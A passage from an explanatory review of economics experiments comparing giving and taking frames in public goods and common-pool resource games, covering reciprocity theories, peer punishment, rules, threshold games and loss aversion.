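| Kindness of the others, students | −48 | −22 | 75 | 53 |
| Kindness of the others, online workers | −46 | −26 | 83 | 68 |
| Guilt about free riding, students | 17 | 12 | 69 | 76 |
| Guilt about free riding, online workers | 20 | 18 | 68 | 66 |

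The students and the online workers both judged giving nothing to be much more unkind than taking everything. They also judged giving everything to be kinder than taking nothing, and giving half to be kinder than leaving half. The difference between giving everything and taking nothing was clear among the students but narrowly missed significance among the online workers.

The kindness ratings follow a similar pattern to the contribution tables. As others contribute more, students' ratings rise about 60 per cent as steeply in Maintenance as in Provision, and contributions in the tables rise about 65 per cent as steeply. When the others contribute nothing, people judge them less harshly in Maintenance and contribute slightly more. If people return the kindness they see, their tables should be flatter in Maintenance, as they are.

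Confusion doesn't seem to produce these judgments. Another 200 students rated kindness after completing the misperception experiment, and the difference in ratings between the games was about the same with or without those who had made mistakes. But a similarity between average ratings and average tables doesn't prove that one causes the other. It would help to know whether the people whose kindness ratings rise most steeply also match others most closely, or whether changing how kind an act seems also changes the response.

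Moral judgments follow a similar pattern. In *Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas* (2011), Robin Cubitt and colleagues found that people considered failing to contribute morally worse than withdrawing everything, according to Gächter and colleagues. Isler and colleagues' participants likewise rated giving nothing as less socially appropriate than withdrawing everything.

These findings are surprising because people often blame someone more for causing harm than for failing to prevent it, so emptying a shared pool should seem worse than not filling one. Fleishman had the same principle in mind when he suggested that people might see taking as exploitative. One possible reason for the opposite result is that the rules of Maintenance explicitly offer every member 20 tokens to withdraw, so taking them may look like accepting a share. In Provision, the whole task is to contribute, and someone who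 gives nothing has declined to take part. None of the surveys tested this explanation.

The survey doesn't support the idea that people free ride more in Maintenance because they feel less guilty about it. Students said they would feel more guilty about free riding on full cooperation in Maintenance than in Provision, which should make them match others more in Maintenance, not less. Among the online workers, the frame made no significant difference to guilt.

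In both surveys people gave their own opinions, which cost them nothing. What people imagine they would feel may also differ from what they feel when money is at stake.

### Four theories of why people match

Inequity aversion fits the results only if people mind being ahead of others more in Provision than in Maintenance, which the theory gives no reason to expect. The guilt survey makes that difference even less plausible. People who are prone to guilt also tend to dislike being ahead, so the students' answers suggest that people would mind being ahead more in Maintenance.

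Theories of reciprocity include kindness but measure it in money. In the version that Gächter and colleagues apply to these games, contributing 10 tokens is neutral, and a person values

own payoff + Y × (own contribution − 10) × (sum, over the other three, of each one's contribution − 10)

where Y is how much she cares about reciprocity. If the others contribute 14 tokens each, the sum is 12, so each extra token that she contributes costs her 0.6 and gives her 12Y in satisfaction. She contributes everything if Y is greater than 0.05, and nothing if it is smaller. If the others contribute 10 or less, she contributes nothing however much she cares about reciprocity.

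The formula predicts no difference between the games, and it also gets some details wrong within each one. It predicts that people contribute nothing when the others contribute 5 tokens, but they contribute 4 to 5 on average. It also predicts that people start to see others as kind at 10 tokens, but according to the fitted ratings they do so at about 6 in Maintenance and between 7 and 8 in Provision. People may be returning kindness, but the fixed midpoint is a poor measure of what they regard as kind.

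Guilt aversion means disliking to give others less than they expect. In a simple version by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg, a person values

own payoff − g × (amount by which her contribution falls short of what she thinks the others expect)

In the four-player game, she contributes what she thinks the others expect if g is greater than 0.6, and nothing if it is smaller. This theory can explain a difference between the tables even if people are equally sensitive to guilt in both games. They only need to believe that others who have contributed expect more in return than others who have held back from taking.

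The beliefs in Bonn are some evidence for this, since people thought that others expected 8.1 tokens from them when giving and 5.3 when taking. Dufwenberg and colleagues found that contributions rose with these second-order beliefs, as guilt aversion predicts. But they first excluded everyone who contributed nothing despite thinking that others expected something, between 28 and 32 per cent of participants in each condition. The theory justifies this, because people who feel little guilt should free ride whatever others expect, but the exclusion also removes many of the people who would have weakened the correlation. First-order beliefs are correlated with contributions too, and they conclude that the results are consistent with both guilt aversion and reciprocity.

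The survey on guilt is evidence against this theory, but it is not conclusive because it measured how guilty people thought they would feel, not what they believed others expected of them. A direct test would require asking for these second-order beliefs for every row of the table, which Gächter and colleagues considered too long and confusing for their participants. A table with only three or four rows might make the test possible.

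Revealed altruism, which James Cox, Daniel Friedman and Vjollca Sadiraj published in 2008, is the only one of the four theories with an explicit reason for a difference in this direction. It starts from the range of earnings that other people's choices leave open to a person. The most she can earn is 20 if the other three contribute nothing, 32 if they contribute 10 each, and 44 if they contribute everything. The theory assumes that she becomes more altruistic towards people who have given her better opportunities, which produces conditional cooperation in both games.

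It then assumes that people respond more strongly to a generous act that changes the status quo than to one that only upholds it. In Provision, the status quo is an empty pool and a maximum of 20, so the others improve her opportunities by contributing. In Maintenance, the status quo is a full pool and a maximum of 44, so the others can only preserve or reduce her opportunities. If they effectively contribute 10 tokens each, her maximum is 32 in both games, up from 20 in Provision and down from 44 in Maintenance.

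Gächter and colleagues illustrate this with a formula like the one for guilt, except that the person dislikes contributing less than the others do. She matches them if the weight on this dislike is greater than 0.6 and contributes nothing if it is smaller. According to the theory, the weight is at least as high in Provision as in Maintenance. Someone with a weight of 0.8 in Provision and 0.7 in Maintenance is a conditional cooperator in both. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.5 matches the others in Provision but free rides in Maintenance.

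If everyone behaved like this, the share of free riders would be higher in Maintenance by as much as the share of conditional cooperators was lower. In the misperception experiment, Maintenance had 17 percentage points fewer conditional cooperators and 12 points more free riders, so the illustration accounts for most of the change. Other types make up the remaining 5 points.

The theory fits the data less well when others cooperate only a little. It predicts that people contribute at least as much in Provision as in Maintenance whenever the others contribute anything. But the lines fitted to the tables in 2017 cross at about 10 tokens, and below that point people contribute more in Maintenance. The kindness survey shows a similar mismatch. If the status quo also affected how kind an act seems, contributing nothing in Provision should seem at least as kind as withdrawing everything in Maintenance,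 but people judge it to be much more unkind.

A theory that fits these results must allow for stronger reactions to both generosity and selfishness in Provision. Revealed altruism explains the stronger reaction to generosity. Gächter and colleagues accept that it doesn't fit all their results and say only that it comes closest.

### Taking when nobody can reciprocate

People might also feel differently about taking than about giving, whatever others have done. Dictator games can test this. One person, the dictator, divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. The dictator usually starts with the money and decides how much to give, but in the taking version the recipient starts with it and the dictator decides how much to take. Reciprocity can't affect the choice because the recipient hasn't done anything for the dictator to respond to.

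Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions. Recipients ended up with 35.5 per cent of the money when dictators took and 27.5 per cent when they gave. This is a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and it was larger when the recipient was a charity. People are therefore somewhat reluctant to take, and this makes them more generous. (Adding an option to take to an ordinary dictator game has a different effect, because people then give less.)

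Reluctance to take can't explain why fewer people match others in Maintenance, since it would make people leave more in the pool. But it may help explain why students contributed more in Maintenance when the others contributed nothing and there was no cooperation to return. They contributed an average of 1.3 tokens in Provision and 3.1 in Maintenance, or about 6 and 16 per cent of the maximum. This difference is in the same direction as the one in dictator games and about as large. Milder judgments of people who take everything could also have this effect, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from reluctance to take.

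The comparison is also limited because the money in a taking version of the dictator game belongs to someone else, while the pool in Maintenance belongs to a group that includes the person taking from it. People may therefore be less reluctant to take from the pool. Dictators also divide a fixed sum, whereas tokens are worth more to the group in the pool than outside it.

Even so, the dictator games make it unlikely that taking simply makes people more selfish. In these games, where there is no cooperation to return, people are at least as generous when they take as when they give. The shortfall in Maintenance appears when others have cooperated a good deal, which suggests that much of it comes from how people respond to others' restraint in taking.

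## Leaders, unequal power, rules and punishment

If people respond less to others' restraint than to their gifts, institutions that rely on reciprocity should work less well in Maintenance. Leading by example relies on it entirely, because the leader cooperates first and hopes that others will follow. But fines make free riding less profitable, so they can affect even people who have no wish to return cooperation.

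### Leading by example

In a leadership game, one member chooses first and the others see her choice before making their own. The tables from Nottingham allow a rough estimate of how the leader's example affects her own earnings. Suppose the three followers respond to her contribution as the students responded to the average contribution of the others, by 0.51 tokens for each token in Provision and 0.33 in Maintenance. If the leader contributes one more token, she loses 0.6 before the followers respond. They then add about 1.5 tokens in Provision, which earns her 0.61, but only 1.0 in Maintenance, which earns her 0.40. She would roughly break even in Provision and lose 0.2 per token in Maintenance.

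This is probably too optimistic for both games, because each follower also has to guess what the other two will do. An advantage of the weaker response in Maintenance is that a bad leader does less damage.

Frackenpohl, Hillenbrand and Kube (2016) studied leaders in both frames in *Leadership effectiveness and institutional frames*. Gächter and colleagues list this experiment among the few on giving and taking that compared more than the size of the pool. The size of the pool alone can't show whether followers respond less to a good example under taking, because it also depends on what the leaders do.

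### Moving last

In 2013, James Cox, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues compared giving and taking when everyone chose at once and when some members chose last. Ramalingam, Morales and Walker (2018) report in *Peer Punishment in Repeated Isomorphic Give and Take Social Dilemmas* that people in this experiment cooperated less under taking in both cases, but that the difference was significant only when some members chose last.

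Revealed altruism predicts this result, because a last mover should respond more generously to a pool that others have built up than to one of the same size that others have drawn down. The last mover responds to a real choice instead of filling in a table, so the difference between the frames is less likely to be a product of the strategy method.

Moving last gives a player more power if she can take what the others left. Suppose that in the four-player game the other three leave all 60 of their tokens in the pool. If she can take only her own 20, she earns 44 by taking them and 32 by leaving them. If she can empty the pool, she earns 80 and the others earn nothing. An earlier player who expects this has a good reason to take her own 20 tokens, even if she would otherwise have matched what the others left.

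A low total in such a game can therefore reflect the early movers' fear as well as the last mover's selfishness. It is also uncertain whether unequal power widens the gap between the frames, since the two versions may differ only by chance, but nothing in these results suggests that it narrows the gap.

### A quota that people agree to

Groups can also set rules for how much their members give or take. In an online experiment with 202 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, researchers tested whether people would follow such a rule. Each person belonged to a community of 100 with a joint account. In the giving version, the joint account was empty and people started with between 1,200 and 2,000 points. In the taking version, the joint account held 120,000 points and people started with between 0 and 800.

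The rule required givers to keep only 1,000 points and takers to take only enough to reach 1,000. Everyone had to select "I agree" before choosing, but there was no penalty for breaking it. Everyone with at least 1,000 points then received an equal share of the joint account. If all 100 members obeyed, each would end up with 1,600 points.

| | Giving | Taking |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 33% | 50% |
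| Followed it exactly | 47% | 25% |
| Gave more or took less than it required | 21% | 26% |

The share of people who broke the rule was 17 percentage points higher under taking than under giving, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 30. Those who broke it did so by similar amounts, on average 386 points under giving and 426 under taking. Agreeing to a quota therefore didn't eliminate the difference between the frames. We can't tell whether it narrowed the difference, because there was no version without a quota.

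The game also differs from the linear public goods game because the researchers did not multiply the points in the joint account. A community had 160,000 points to share whether or not its members obeyed, so obeying made the shares more equal but did not make the group richer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether people follow a rule for fair sharing than about whether they give up money for a larger common benefit.

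Some participants may also have misunderstood the rule. About a quarter of takers took less than they needed to reach 1,000 points, which disqualified them from a share of the joint account. Among takers who started with 800 points, 80 per cent broke the rule, compared with 21 per cent of those who started with nothing. Greed might explain the difference, but so might confusion, because someone who thought she could take up to 1,000 points would break the rule if she started with 800 and obey it if she started with none.

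### Letting members fine one another

Punishment is the only one of these institutions found to bring cooperation in the two games to about the same level. In the fourth experiment of their 2017 paper, Gächter and colleagues had 172 students play for 27 rounds in fixed groups of four. After each round, members saw what each of the others had done and could assign up to 5 punishment points to each of them. Each point cost the assigner 1 money unit and the recipient 3. The screen listed the other members in a new random order every round, so nobody could track an individual across rounds.

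| Average tokens in the pool with punishment (out of 80) | Maintenance | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 42.4 | 37.1 |
| Rounds 1–9 | 39.2 | 41.4 |
| Rounds 10–18 | 42.3 | 43.8 |
| Rounds 19–27 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| All rounds | 43.1 | 44.1 |

Without punishment, the averages over all rounds were 10.6 in Maintenance and 16.9 in Provision. Punishment therefore made the pool about four times as large in Maintenance and two and a half times as large in Provision. With punishment, cooperation also no longer declined over time.

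Groups varied a great deal, so the averages over all rounds are not enough to show that punishment closed the original gap of 6 tokens. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference with punishment runs from about 14 tokens more in Maintenance to about 16 fewer, and the original gap is well within this range.

The first round gives stronger evidence. Without punishment, groups started at 27.7 tokens in Maintenance and 41.3 in Provision. With punishment, the Maintenance groups started 15 tokens higher and the Provision groups 4 tokens lower. These two changes differ by 19 tokens, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 7 to 31 calculated from the published standard deviations. The gap in conditional cooperators was as large in this sample as in the others, so the students who could punish were no more alike in their willingness to match others.

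Nobody had paid a fine when they made these first choices, so the threat alone must have been enough to affect them. It may have had a larger effect in Maintenance because there were more free riders to deter. In this sample, 35 per cent of students in Maintenance were free riders according to their tables, compared with 18 per cent in Provision.

### Harder fines for taking

Once play began, students also punished more severely in Maintenance. For each token that another member's effective contribution fell below their own, they assigned an average of 0.117 punishment points in Maintenance and 0.072 in Provision. The difference was not due to a larger share of people punishing.

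These figures show whether free riding still paid. Holding back a token gains a member 0.6. If the other three have all contributed more than she has, the extra fines for that token come to

Maintenance: 3 people × 0.117 points × 3 = 1.05

Provision: 3 people × 0.072 points × 3 = 0.65

Free riding therefore loses money in both games, but only slightly in Provision. If only two members punish, the fine is 0.70 in Maintenance and 0.43 in Provision, so free riding still loses money in Maintenance but makes money in Provision.

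Free riders punished too. In Maintenance, students of every type assigned between 0.11 and 0.12 punishment points per token. In Provision, conditional cooperators and free riders assigned about 0.09, while everyone else assigned only 0.03. Someone who never returns cooperation in a one-shot game can still have a selfish reason to punish in a fixed group, because she benefits if the others contribute more in later rounds.

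That reason was stronger in Maintenance, where fines had more effect. For each point they received, members who had contributed less than the average of the others raised their contribution in the next round by 1.24 tokens in Maintenance and 0.62 in Provision. Each extra token in the pool pays 0.4 to the person who assigned the point, so if the effect lasted, she would recover the cost of the point in about two rounds in Maintenance and four in Provision.

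Some of this increase might have happened without fines, because the people who received the most points had usually contributed the least and had more room to increase their contributions. But this is unlikely to explain the difference between the games. Each point corresponded to a larger shortfall in Provision, so this effect should have made the increase per point larger there.

People in Maintenance reacted more strongly to others' selfishness than people in Provision when they could impose fines, but less strongly when they could respond only by cooperating less. Gächter and colleagues measured the second reaction in the fixed groups without punishment. If the others had contributed 10 tokens less than a person had, her next contribution fell by about 5.5 tokens in Maintenance and 7.1 in Provision. This is evidence against the explanation that people in Maintenance are always more inclined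 to punish. Gächter and colleagues suggest that groups in Maintenance need stronger incentives because fewer of their members cooperate voluntarily.

### Does punishment make groups richer?

A larger pool does not necessarily leave a group better off, because each punishment point destroys 4 money units in total. Ramalingam and colleagues measured both cooperation and earnings among 188 students at the University of East Anglia, in 47 fixed groups of four. Each token in the pool paid 0.5 to every member. All groups played ten rounds without punishment. About half then played 20 rounds with fines at the same price as in Nottingham, and the others played 20 more without fines. The instructions for both games stressed the benefit of having tokens in the pool.

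| Average over the last 20 rounds | Giving, no punishment | Giving, punishment | Taking, no punishment | Taking, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the pool (out of 80) | 41.9 | 63.1 | 30.1 | 69.2 |
| Group earnings per round | 121.9 | 126.3 | 110.1 | 135.4 |

Punishment significantly raised contributions in both frames, but it significantly raised earnings only in the taking frame. Without fines, a group in this game earns 80 plus the number of tokens in the pool. Given their contributions, the giving groups with punishment would have earned 143 per round without fines, so fines cost them about 17, most of what they gained from greater cooperation. The taking groups gained more from cooperation and lost about 14 to fines.

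Ramalingam and colleagues report that punishment raised contributions significantly more under taking (39 tokens) than under giving (21 tokens). Their test subtracted the average of the groups without punishment from the result of each group with it. This treated the average as exact, although it came from only 11 groups under giving and 12 under taking. Including the uncertainty in those averages gives the 18-token difference a rough 95 per cent interval of −4 to 40 tokens. The difference is in the same direction as the Nottingham result, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published test suggests.

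Without punishment, the difference between the frames is also uncertain. The pool was 12 tokens smaller in the taking frame, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for each group's contributions in the previous round.

The results of the two experiments also differ on how people punish takers more. In East Anglia, more members punished the lowest contributor under taking than under giving, and the chance of being fined rose faster as a person's contribution fell further below the others'. The total points that low contributors received did not differ significantly between the frames. In Nottingham, people assigned more points under taking for the same shortfall, and the number of people punishing did not explain the difference.

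### Why more people might punish takers

To explain why more people punish under taking, Ramalingam and colleagues start from inequity aversion. Suppose three people have cooperated fully and one has free ridden. One of the three considers buying one more point. It costs her 1 and takes 3 from the free rider, so she is 2 less behind him. If the other two cooperators are each buying a point as well, refusing to do so would put her 1 ahead of both of them, which she also dislikes. She buys the point if

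(2α + 2β) / 3 > 1

or α + β > 1.5, where α is how much she minds being behind and β how much she minds being ahead. If the other two are not punishing, she never buys it, because she would fall behind them by as much in total as she gained on the free rider. Punishment in this theory therefore requires company.

Ramalingam and colleagues then assume that α is larger when people take. They justify this with revealed altruism. People should react more strongly to someone who takes from a full pool, which upsets the status quo, than to someone who gives nothing to an empty one, which leaves it unchanged. For example, a person with a β of 0.5 whose α is 0.9 under giving and 1.1 under taking would punish only a taker.

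Gächter and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar results. They think revealed altruism explains why people reciprocate gifts more than restraint, but that punishment doesn't follow the theory. The tables support their caution. If taking provoked a stronger reaction in general, people would contribute less in Maintenance than in Provision when the others contribute nothing, but they don't. Ramalingam and colleagues' reading of the theory fits the fines better than it fits the tables.

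Heavier fines for takers also conflict with what people say about free riding. The published version of the article, *Peer punishment of acts of omission versus acts of commission* (Ramalingam, Morales and Walker, 2019), describes the results as consistent with people judging taking more harshly than not giving. However, Cubitt, Drouvelis, Gächter and a fourth researcher found the opposite in their surveys of moral judgments, and the kindness ratings from Nottingham show the same pattern as the surveys. Stronger disapproval may therefore not be why people fine takers more heavily.

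### Does repetition explain the difference?

The difference in punishment disappears when people play only once. *Framing and free riding* (Cubitt, Drouvelis and Gächter, 2010) measured punishment and self-reported emotions in a one-shot linear public goods game. For a given pattern of contributions, neither depended on whether people were giving or taking. This result differs from the surveys, which would suggest harsher punishment for failing to give, and from the repeated games, where people punished takers harder.

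Repetition could explain why these results conflict with those from the repeated games. A person who will never meet the others again can punish only to express disapproval or to even out earnings. In a fixed group, she can also punish to make the others cooperate later, and the Nottingham results suggest that this works better in Maintenance. People who noticed how others responded to fines would have had a reason to fine more in Maintenance, even if they thought taking was no worse than failing to give.

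Alternatively, the one-shot game may have missed a real difference. In Nottingham, each person who had contributed more punished a shortfall of 10 tokens with about 1.2 points in Maintenance and 0.7 in Provision. A difference of half a point is hard to detect when each participant has only one chance to punish. The repeated game provides far more decisions, but people in the same group influence one another, and the analysis assumes that the effect of a shortfall is the same in every group with a given frame. If groups differ in how harshly they punish, the evidence for a difference between the frames is weaker than it seems.

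None of these experiments varied repetition itself, so its role remains a plausible guess. Adding punishment to a game with changing groups would be one way to test it. A fine might still make a low contributor cooperate more, but mostly strangers would benefit. If people punished takers harder only in fixed groups, their motive would probably be their own later earnings. If they also did so in changing groups, some other motive must develop with experience. So far, the evidence that fines can close the gap comes only from groups whose members keep meeting.

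## Thresholds and resources that run down

Nearly all the experiments so far used linear games, where each token of cooperation costs the same whatever the others do. Few real dilemmas are like this. When other crews catch less, fish become easier to catch, so a crew gives up more by holding back. A flood wall with a gap protects nobody, so one more contribution may be worth a great deal or nothing.

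### When others' restraint makes taking pay

Isaksen and colleagues tested benefit and harm wording in three games: a linear public goods game, a non-linear one and a common-pool resource game. Each of the 312 participants, all students at the University of Oslo, played one game under one wording for ten rounds in a fixed group of four. Everyone had 60 tokens to divide between two accounts in each round, so the frames differed only in how they described the externality, not in where the tokens started.

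The choice in the common-pool resource game resembles one between a steady job and fishing. A token in the safe account pays 40. A token in the resource pays 240 minus the number of tokens that all four members have put there:

payoff = 40 × (own tokens in the safe account) + (240 − everyone's tokens in the resource) × (own tokens in the resource)

The group earns the most if each member puts 25 tokens in the resource. Each then earns 4,900 units, or 245 Norwegian kroner. If all four are selfish, each puts in 40 and earns 4,000 units. The formula gives a member's most profitable choice, given what the others do.

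| Tokens each of the others puts in the resource | Most profitable reply | Earnings from that reply | Earnings from matching the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60 | 6,300 | 4,900 |
| 30 | 55 | 5,425 | 4,800 |
| 40 | 40 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 60 | 10 | 2,500 | 0 |

A player gains more from taking when the others take less, so economists call these choices strategic substitutes. In the linear game, by contrast, contributing nothing is the most profitable choice whatever the others do.

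The more the others cut back, the more a person gains by not matching them. If all four members put 40 tokens into the commons, she gains nothing by adding another. If all four put in 25, another token earns her 74 and costs each of the others 25. Under inequity aversion, she resists adding it only if β, the weight on her dislike of being ahead, is at least about 0.75. In Isaksen and colleagues' linear game, a weight of 0.5 is enough at every level of cooperation. Someone with a weight of 0.6 would therefore match full cooperation in the linear game, but in the commons she would stop matching once the others had cut back to about 31 tokens.

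In the non-linear public goods game, how much a selfish member contributes also depends on what the others contribute, because each extra token in the pool adds less than the one before. A selfish member contributes all 60 tokens if the others contribute nothing, 20 if they contribute 20 each, and nothing if they contribute 50 each, the level that is best for the group.

### What the wording changed

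Isaksen and colleagues put the three games on one scale, where 0 per cent is the selfish equilibrium and 100 per cent is the best outcome for the group. A negative figure means people cooperated less than selfish players would.

| Game | Groups | Cooperation, benefit wording | Cooperation, harm wording | Difference in tokens (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public good | 27 | 46% | 26% | 12 |
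| Non-linear public good | 12 | 21% | 18% | 1 |
| Common-pool resource | 39 | −3% | −13% | 1.5 |

The benefit wording clearly raised cooperation in the linear game but not in the non-linear one. For the common-pool resource, a comparison of group averages gives a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual cut-off, but a regression that allows for group members influencing one another gives 0.123. There was also no gap between the wordings in the first three rounds, when a wording that changes what people expect of one another should matter most.

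Isaksen and colleagues conclude that the wording loses its effect when choices are strategic substitutes, meaning that restraint by others raises the reward for taking. In the linear game, people who want to match others can settle on high or low cooperation, so wording that makes them more hopeful may move the group towards the higher level. With strategic substitutes, high cooperation is harder to sustain, so there may be no higher level for the wording to move the group towards. People's choices over time fit this account. In the linear game, they cooperated more after others had cooperated, while in the common-pool resource game they took more two rounds after others had held back.

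A 1999 experiment by Marc Willinger and Anthony Ziegelmeyer also fits. They did find an effect of the wording in a non-linear game, but the diminishing returns were in the private account, and others' contributions did not make free riding more tempting. Non-linear payoffs alone therefore did not remove the effect.

Isaksen and colleagues also take their results as evidence against Andreoni's warm glow, which should raise cooperation in all three games. A rough calculation shows that some of the games test this better than others. If the benefit wording made each cooperative token feel worth half a krone more, the selfish equilibrium in the common-pool resource game would fall only from 40 tokens in the resource to 38. The actual difference between the wordings was 1.5 tokens. In the non-linear public goods game, the same change would raise contributions from 20 tokens to 32.5. The actual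 difference was 1 token, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 7 fewer tokens under benefit wording to 9 more. The evidence against a glow of that size therefore comes almost entirely from the non-linear public goods game, which only 12 groups played.

The contrast between the linear game and the commons is less certain than it looks in the table. The framing effects in the two games differ by about 10 percentage points, but the published standard errors imply a rough interval for that difference of −8 to 29 points, which includes zero. The evidence is stronger for the claim in the article's title, *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons*, because even with the benefit wording, students took slightly more than selfish players would have.

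### Who gains when someone holds back

A common-pool resource also differs from both public goods games in how it divides the benefits of cooperation. In the linear game, a contributed token pays everyone the same. In the commons, each token kept out of the resource raises the return on every token still in it by 1, so a member with 60 tokens there gains 60, while a member with 10 gains 10. The members who restrain themselves least therefore gain the most from others' restraint. Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud emphasize this rivalry.

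The working paper *The Role of Rivalry. Public Goods versus Common-Pool Resources* reports an experiment in which participants in both a public good game and a common-pool resource game began fairly close to the best outcome for the group, then moved towards the selfish equilibrium of their game. People may therefore start with similar goodwill in a commons and a public good but reach different outcomes because the payoffs differ.

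In Oslo, cooperation was highest in the linear game and lowest in the commons, even though the financial incentive to cooperate was weakest in the linear game and strongest in the commons. At the levels people chose, a cooperative token returned about 50 per cent as much to its owner as a selfish one in the linear game, about 65 per cent in the non-linear public good and over 100 per cent in the commons. Isaksen and colleagues suggest that people may be put off by not knowing how much their restraint will achieve or who will benefit. They did not test this, and the games differ in too many respects for the comparison to show whether it is correct.

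### Reaching a threshold

A threshold changes the incentives more drastically. In one much-used game, each of five people either cooperates or does not, and the group gets the good only if at least three cooperate. Payoffs in cents are the same whether people give 60 cents or refrain from taking them:

| | Fewer than three cooperate | Three or more cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who cooperates | 0 | 185 |
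| Someone who does not | 60 | 245 |

If exactly two others cooperate, a selfish person earns 185 by joining them and 60 by not joining. In every other case, cooperating costs her 60 and doesn't affect whether the group reaches the threshold. Free riding is therefore no longer a dominant strategy. The game has equilibria in which exactly three people cooperate and another in which nobody does, so part of the difficulty is coordination.

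Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman (1998), in *Public good provision and public bad prevention*, had people play such a game for twenty rounds. Behaviour was similar in the two frames for about five rounds, then began to diverge, and the gap kept growing. According to Cartwright, Stepanova and Xue (2019), in *Impulse balance and framing effects in threshold public good games*, people cooperated 51.5 per cent of the time when giving and 39.9 per cent when taking. Simulations by Sonnemans and his co-authors suggested that if play continued, groups in the taking frame would typically end up failing every round.

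Kotani and colleagues suspected that the earlier design had contributed to the gap. Groups had stayed together, so people could cooperate to influence later rounds, and the experimenters had asked players during the game how much influence they thought they had. Kotani and colleagues kept the payoffs but reshuffled the groups every round and asked no questions. Their 80 students in Yokohama cooperated 38.6 per cent of the time when giving and 35.5 per cent when taking, not a significant difference. Cooperation in the taking frame also did not decline over the ten rounds.

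Perhaps the gap appears only in a stable group, where people learn from one another's choices. But with only 40 students per frame, Kotani and colleagues could easily have missed a gap as large as the earlier one. Douadia Bougherara and two colleagues (2011) let participants contribute any amount towards the threshold. They contributed more when creating a good than when maintaining one, and again most of the difference developed during play.

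### Regret as a guide to the next round

Cartwright and colleagues explain the slow divergence with impulse balance theory. After each round, a person compares what she earned with what the other choice would have earned, and feels an impulse towards the better choice. The strength of the impulse equals the amount she missed out on.

In this version, each person has 6 units to give or take, and the good is worth either 13 or 31 units to everyone. Someone who cooperated when the group failed, or when it would have succeeded without her, wishes she had the 6 units. Someone who held back when the group was one person short earned 6 units but could have had 13 or 31, so she missed out on 7 or 25 more.

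The frame matters because of a further assumption that people respond fully to impulses towards the action the experimenter asks about, and less to impulses away from it. That action is contributing in the giving frame and withdrawing in the taking frame. If impulses away from the action count half as much, the weighted impulses after a disappointing round are as follows.

| | Giving, good worth 13 | Taking, good worth 13 | Giving, good worth 31 | Taking, good worth 31 |
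|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push to stop cooperating | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Push to start cooperating | 7 | 3.5 | 25 | 12.5 |

In the giving frame, the push to cooperate is stronger than the opposing push for both goods. In the taking frame, it is stronger only for the more valuable good, so the frame should matter less for that good.

The theory also needs to know how often each disappointment occurs. Let p be the chance that a person cooperates, V the value of the good and q the chance that exactly two of the other four cooperate, which is 6p²(1 − p)². In the giving frame, the two pushes balance when

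(1 − p) × q × (V − 6) = ½ × p × (1 − q) × 6

In the taking frame, the ½ moves to the left-hand side of the equation. For a good worth 13, the giving equation balances at a cooperation rate of 57 per cent, but the taking equation balances only when nobody cooperates, because any cooperation makes the push to withdraw stronger than the push to hold back.

Cartwright and colleagues tested these predictions with 60 people in Britain and 120 in China. Participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five with one value of the good, then 20 rounds in new groups with the other value.

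| | Giving, good worth 13 | Taking, good worth 13 | Giving, good worth 31 | Taking, good worth 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cooperation | 57% | 0% | 72% | 55% |
| Actual cooperation | 56.3% | 40.7% | 73.1% | 62.4% |
| Predicted share of rounds reaching the threshold | 63% | 0% | 87% | 59% |
| Actual share of rounds reaching the threshold | 64.7% | 42.2% | 90.6% | 79.4% |

Groups reached the threshold more often when giving than when taking. As the theory predicts, the gap was larger for the less valuable good (22.5 percentage points) than for the more valuable one (11.2 points). When each group counts as one observation, only the larger gap is significant, and only at the 10 per cent level. Regressions on individual rounds give much stronger results, but they rest on a small number of sessions.

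The theory's predictions are very accurate for giving but poor for taking. Cooperation should disappear when people take and the good is worth 13, but it held at about 41 per cent. Cartwright and colleagues acknowledge that the data fit better if the weaker impulse counts about half as much as the other when people give, and about equally when they take. The frame would then change the weight, and the theory would no longer explain why.

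Changes in people's choices between rounds support part of the mechanism. When someone did not cooperate and the group fell one cooperator short of the threshold, the estimated chance that she would cooperate in the next round was 33.9 per cent in the giving frame and 17.9 per cent in the taking frame. The theory also implies that cooperators are more likely to stop cooperating in the taking frame, but the frames did not differ significantly in this respect.

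Evidence about the regret itself is mixed. In the 1998 experiment, people in the giving frame were least satisfied when they had held back and the group was one contributor short. In the taking frame, they were least satisfied when they had refrained from taking but the group failed anyway. The theory depends on this reversal. In the questionnaire Cartwright and colleagues used, however, people in both frames were least satisfied when they had cooperated in vain.

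The design also doesn't show which part of the frame mattered. The giving instructions described the benefit of giving tokens, and the taking instructions described the harm of withdrawing them. Under the distinctions Cartwright himself drew in 2016, the two versions therefore differ in how they describe the externality as well as in whether people give or take.

### Loss aversion when everyone is needed

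Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, can favour the taking frame. Suppose each member of a group of three receives 50 only if all three contribute. Contributing costs one member 20. She thinks there is an even chance that both others will contribute, and she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains.

If the group doesn't yet have the prize, contributing gives her an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 20. The loss feels like 40, so the gamble is worth ½ × 30 − ½ × 40 = −5, and she keeps her money. If the group already has the prize and may lose it, contributing gives her an even chance of losing nothing or losing 50, which on average feels like a loss of 50. Not contributing saves her 20 but loses the prize for certain, a net loss of 30 that feels like 60, so she contributes. The amounts at stake are the same, but loss aversion makes her afraid of wasting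 her contribution when the group lacks the prize and of losing the prize when the group has it.

In *Framing Effects in Public Goods* (2008), Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and colleagues ran a game like this with 144 students in Alicante. Each student played 24 rounds in each frame, in groups of three that changed every round. The prize was always 50 pesetas, the cost of contributing varied at random up to 55, and the threshold was one, two or three contributors.

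| Contributors needed | Contributed to gain the prize | Contributed to keep the prize | Groups that gained the prize | Groups that kept the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 36% | 28% | 74% | 63% |
| Two of three | 39% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
| All three | 31% | 58% | 4% | 21% |

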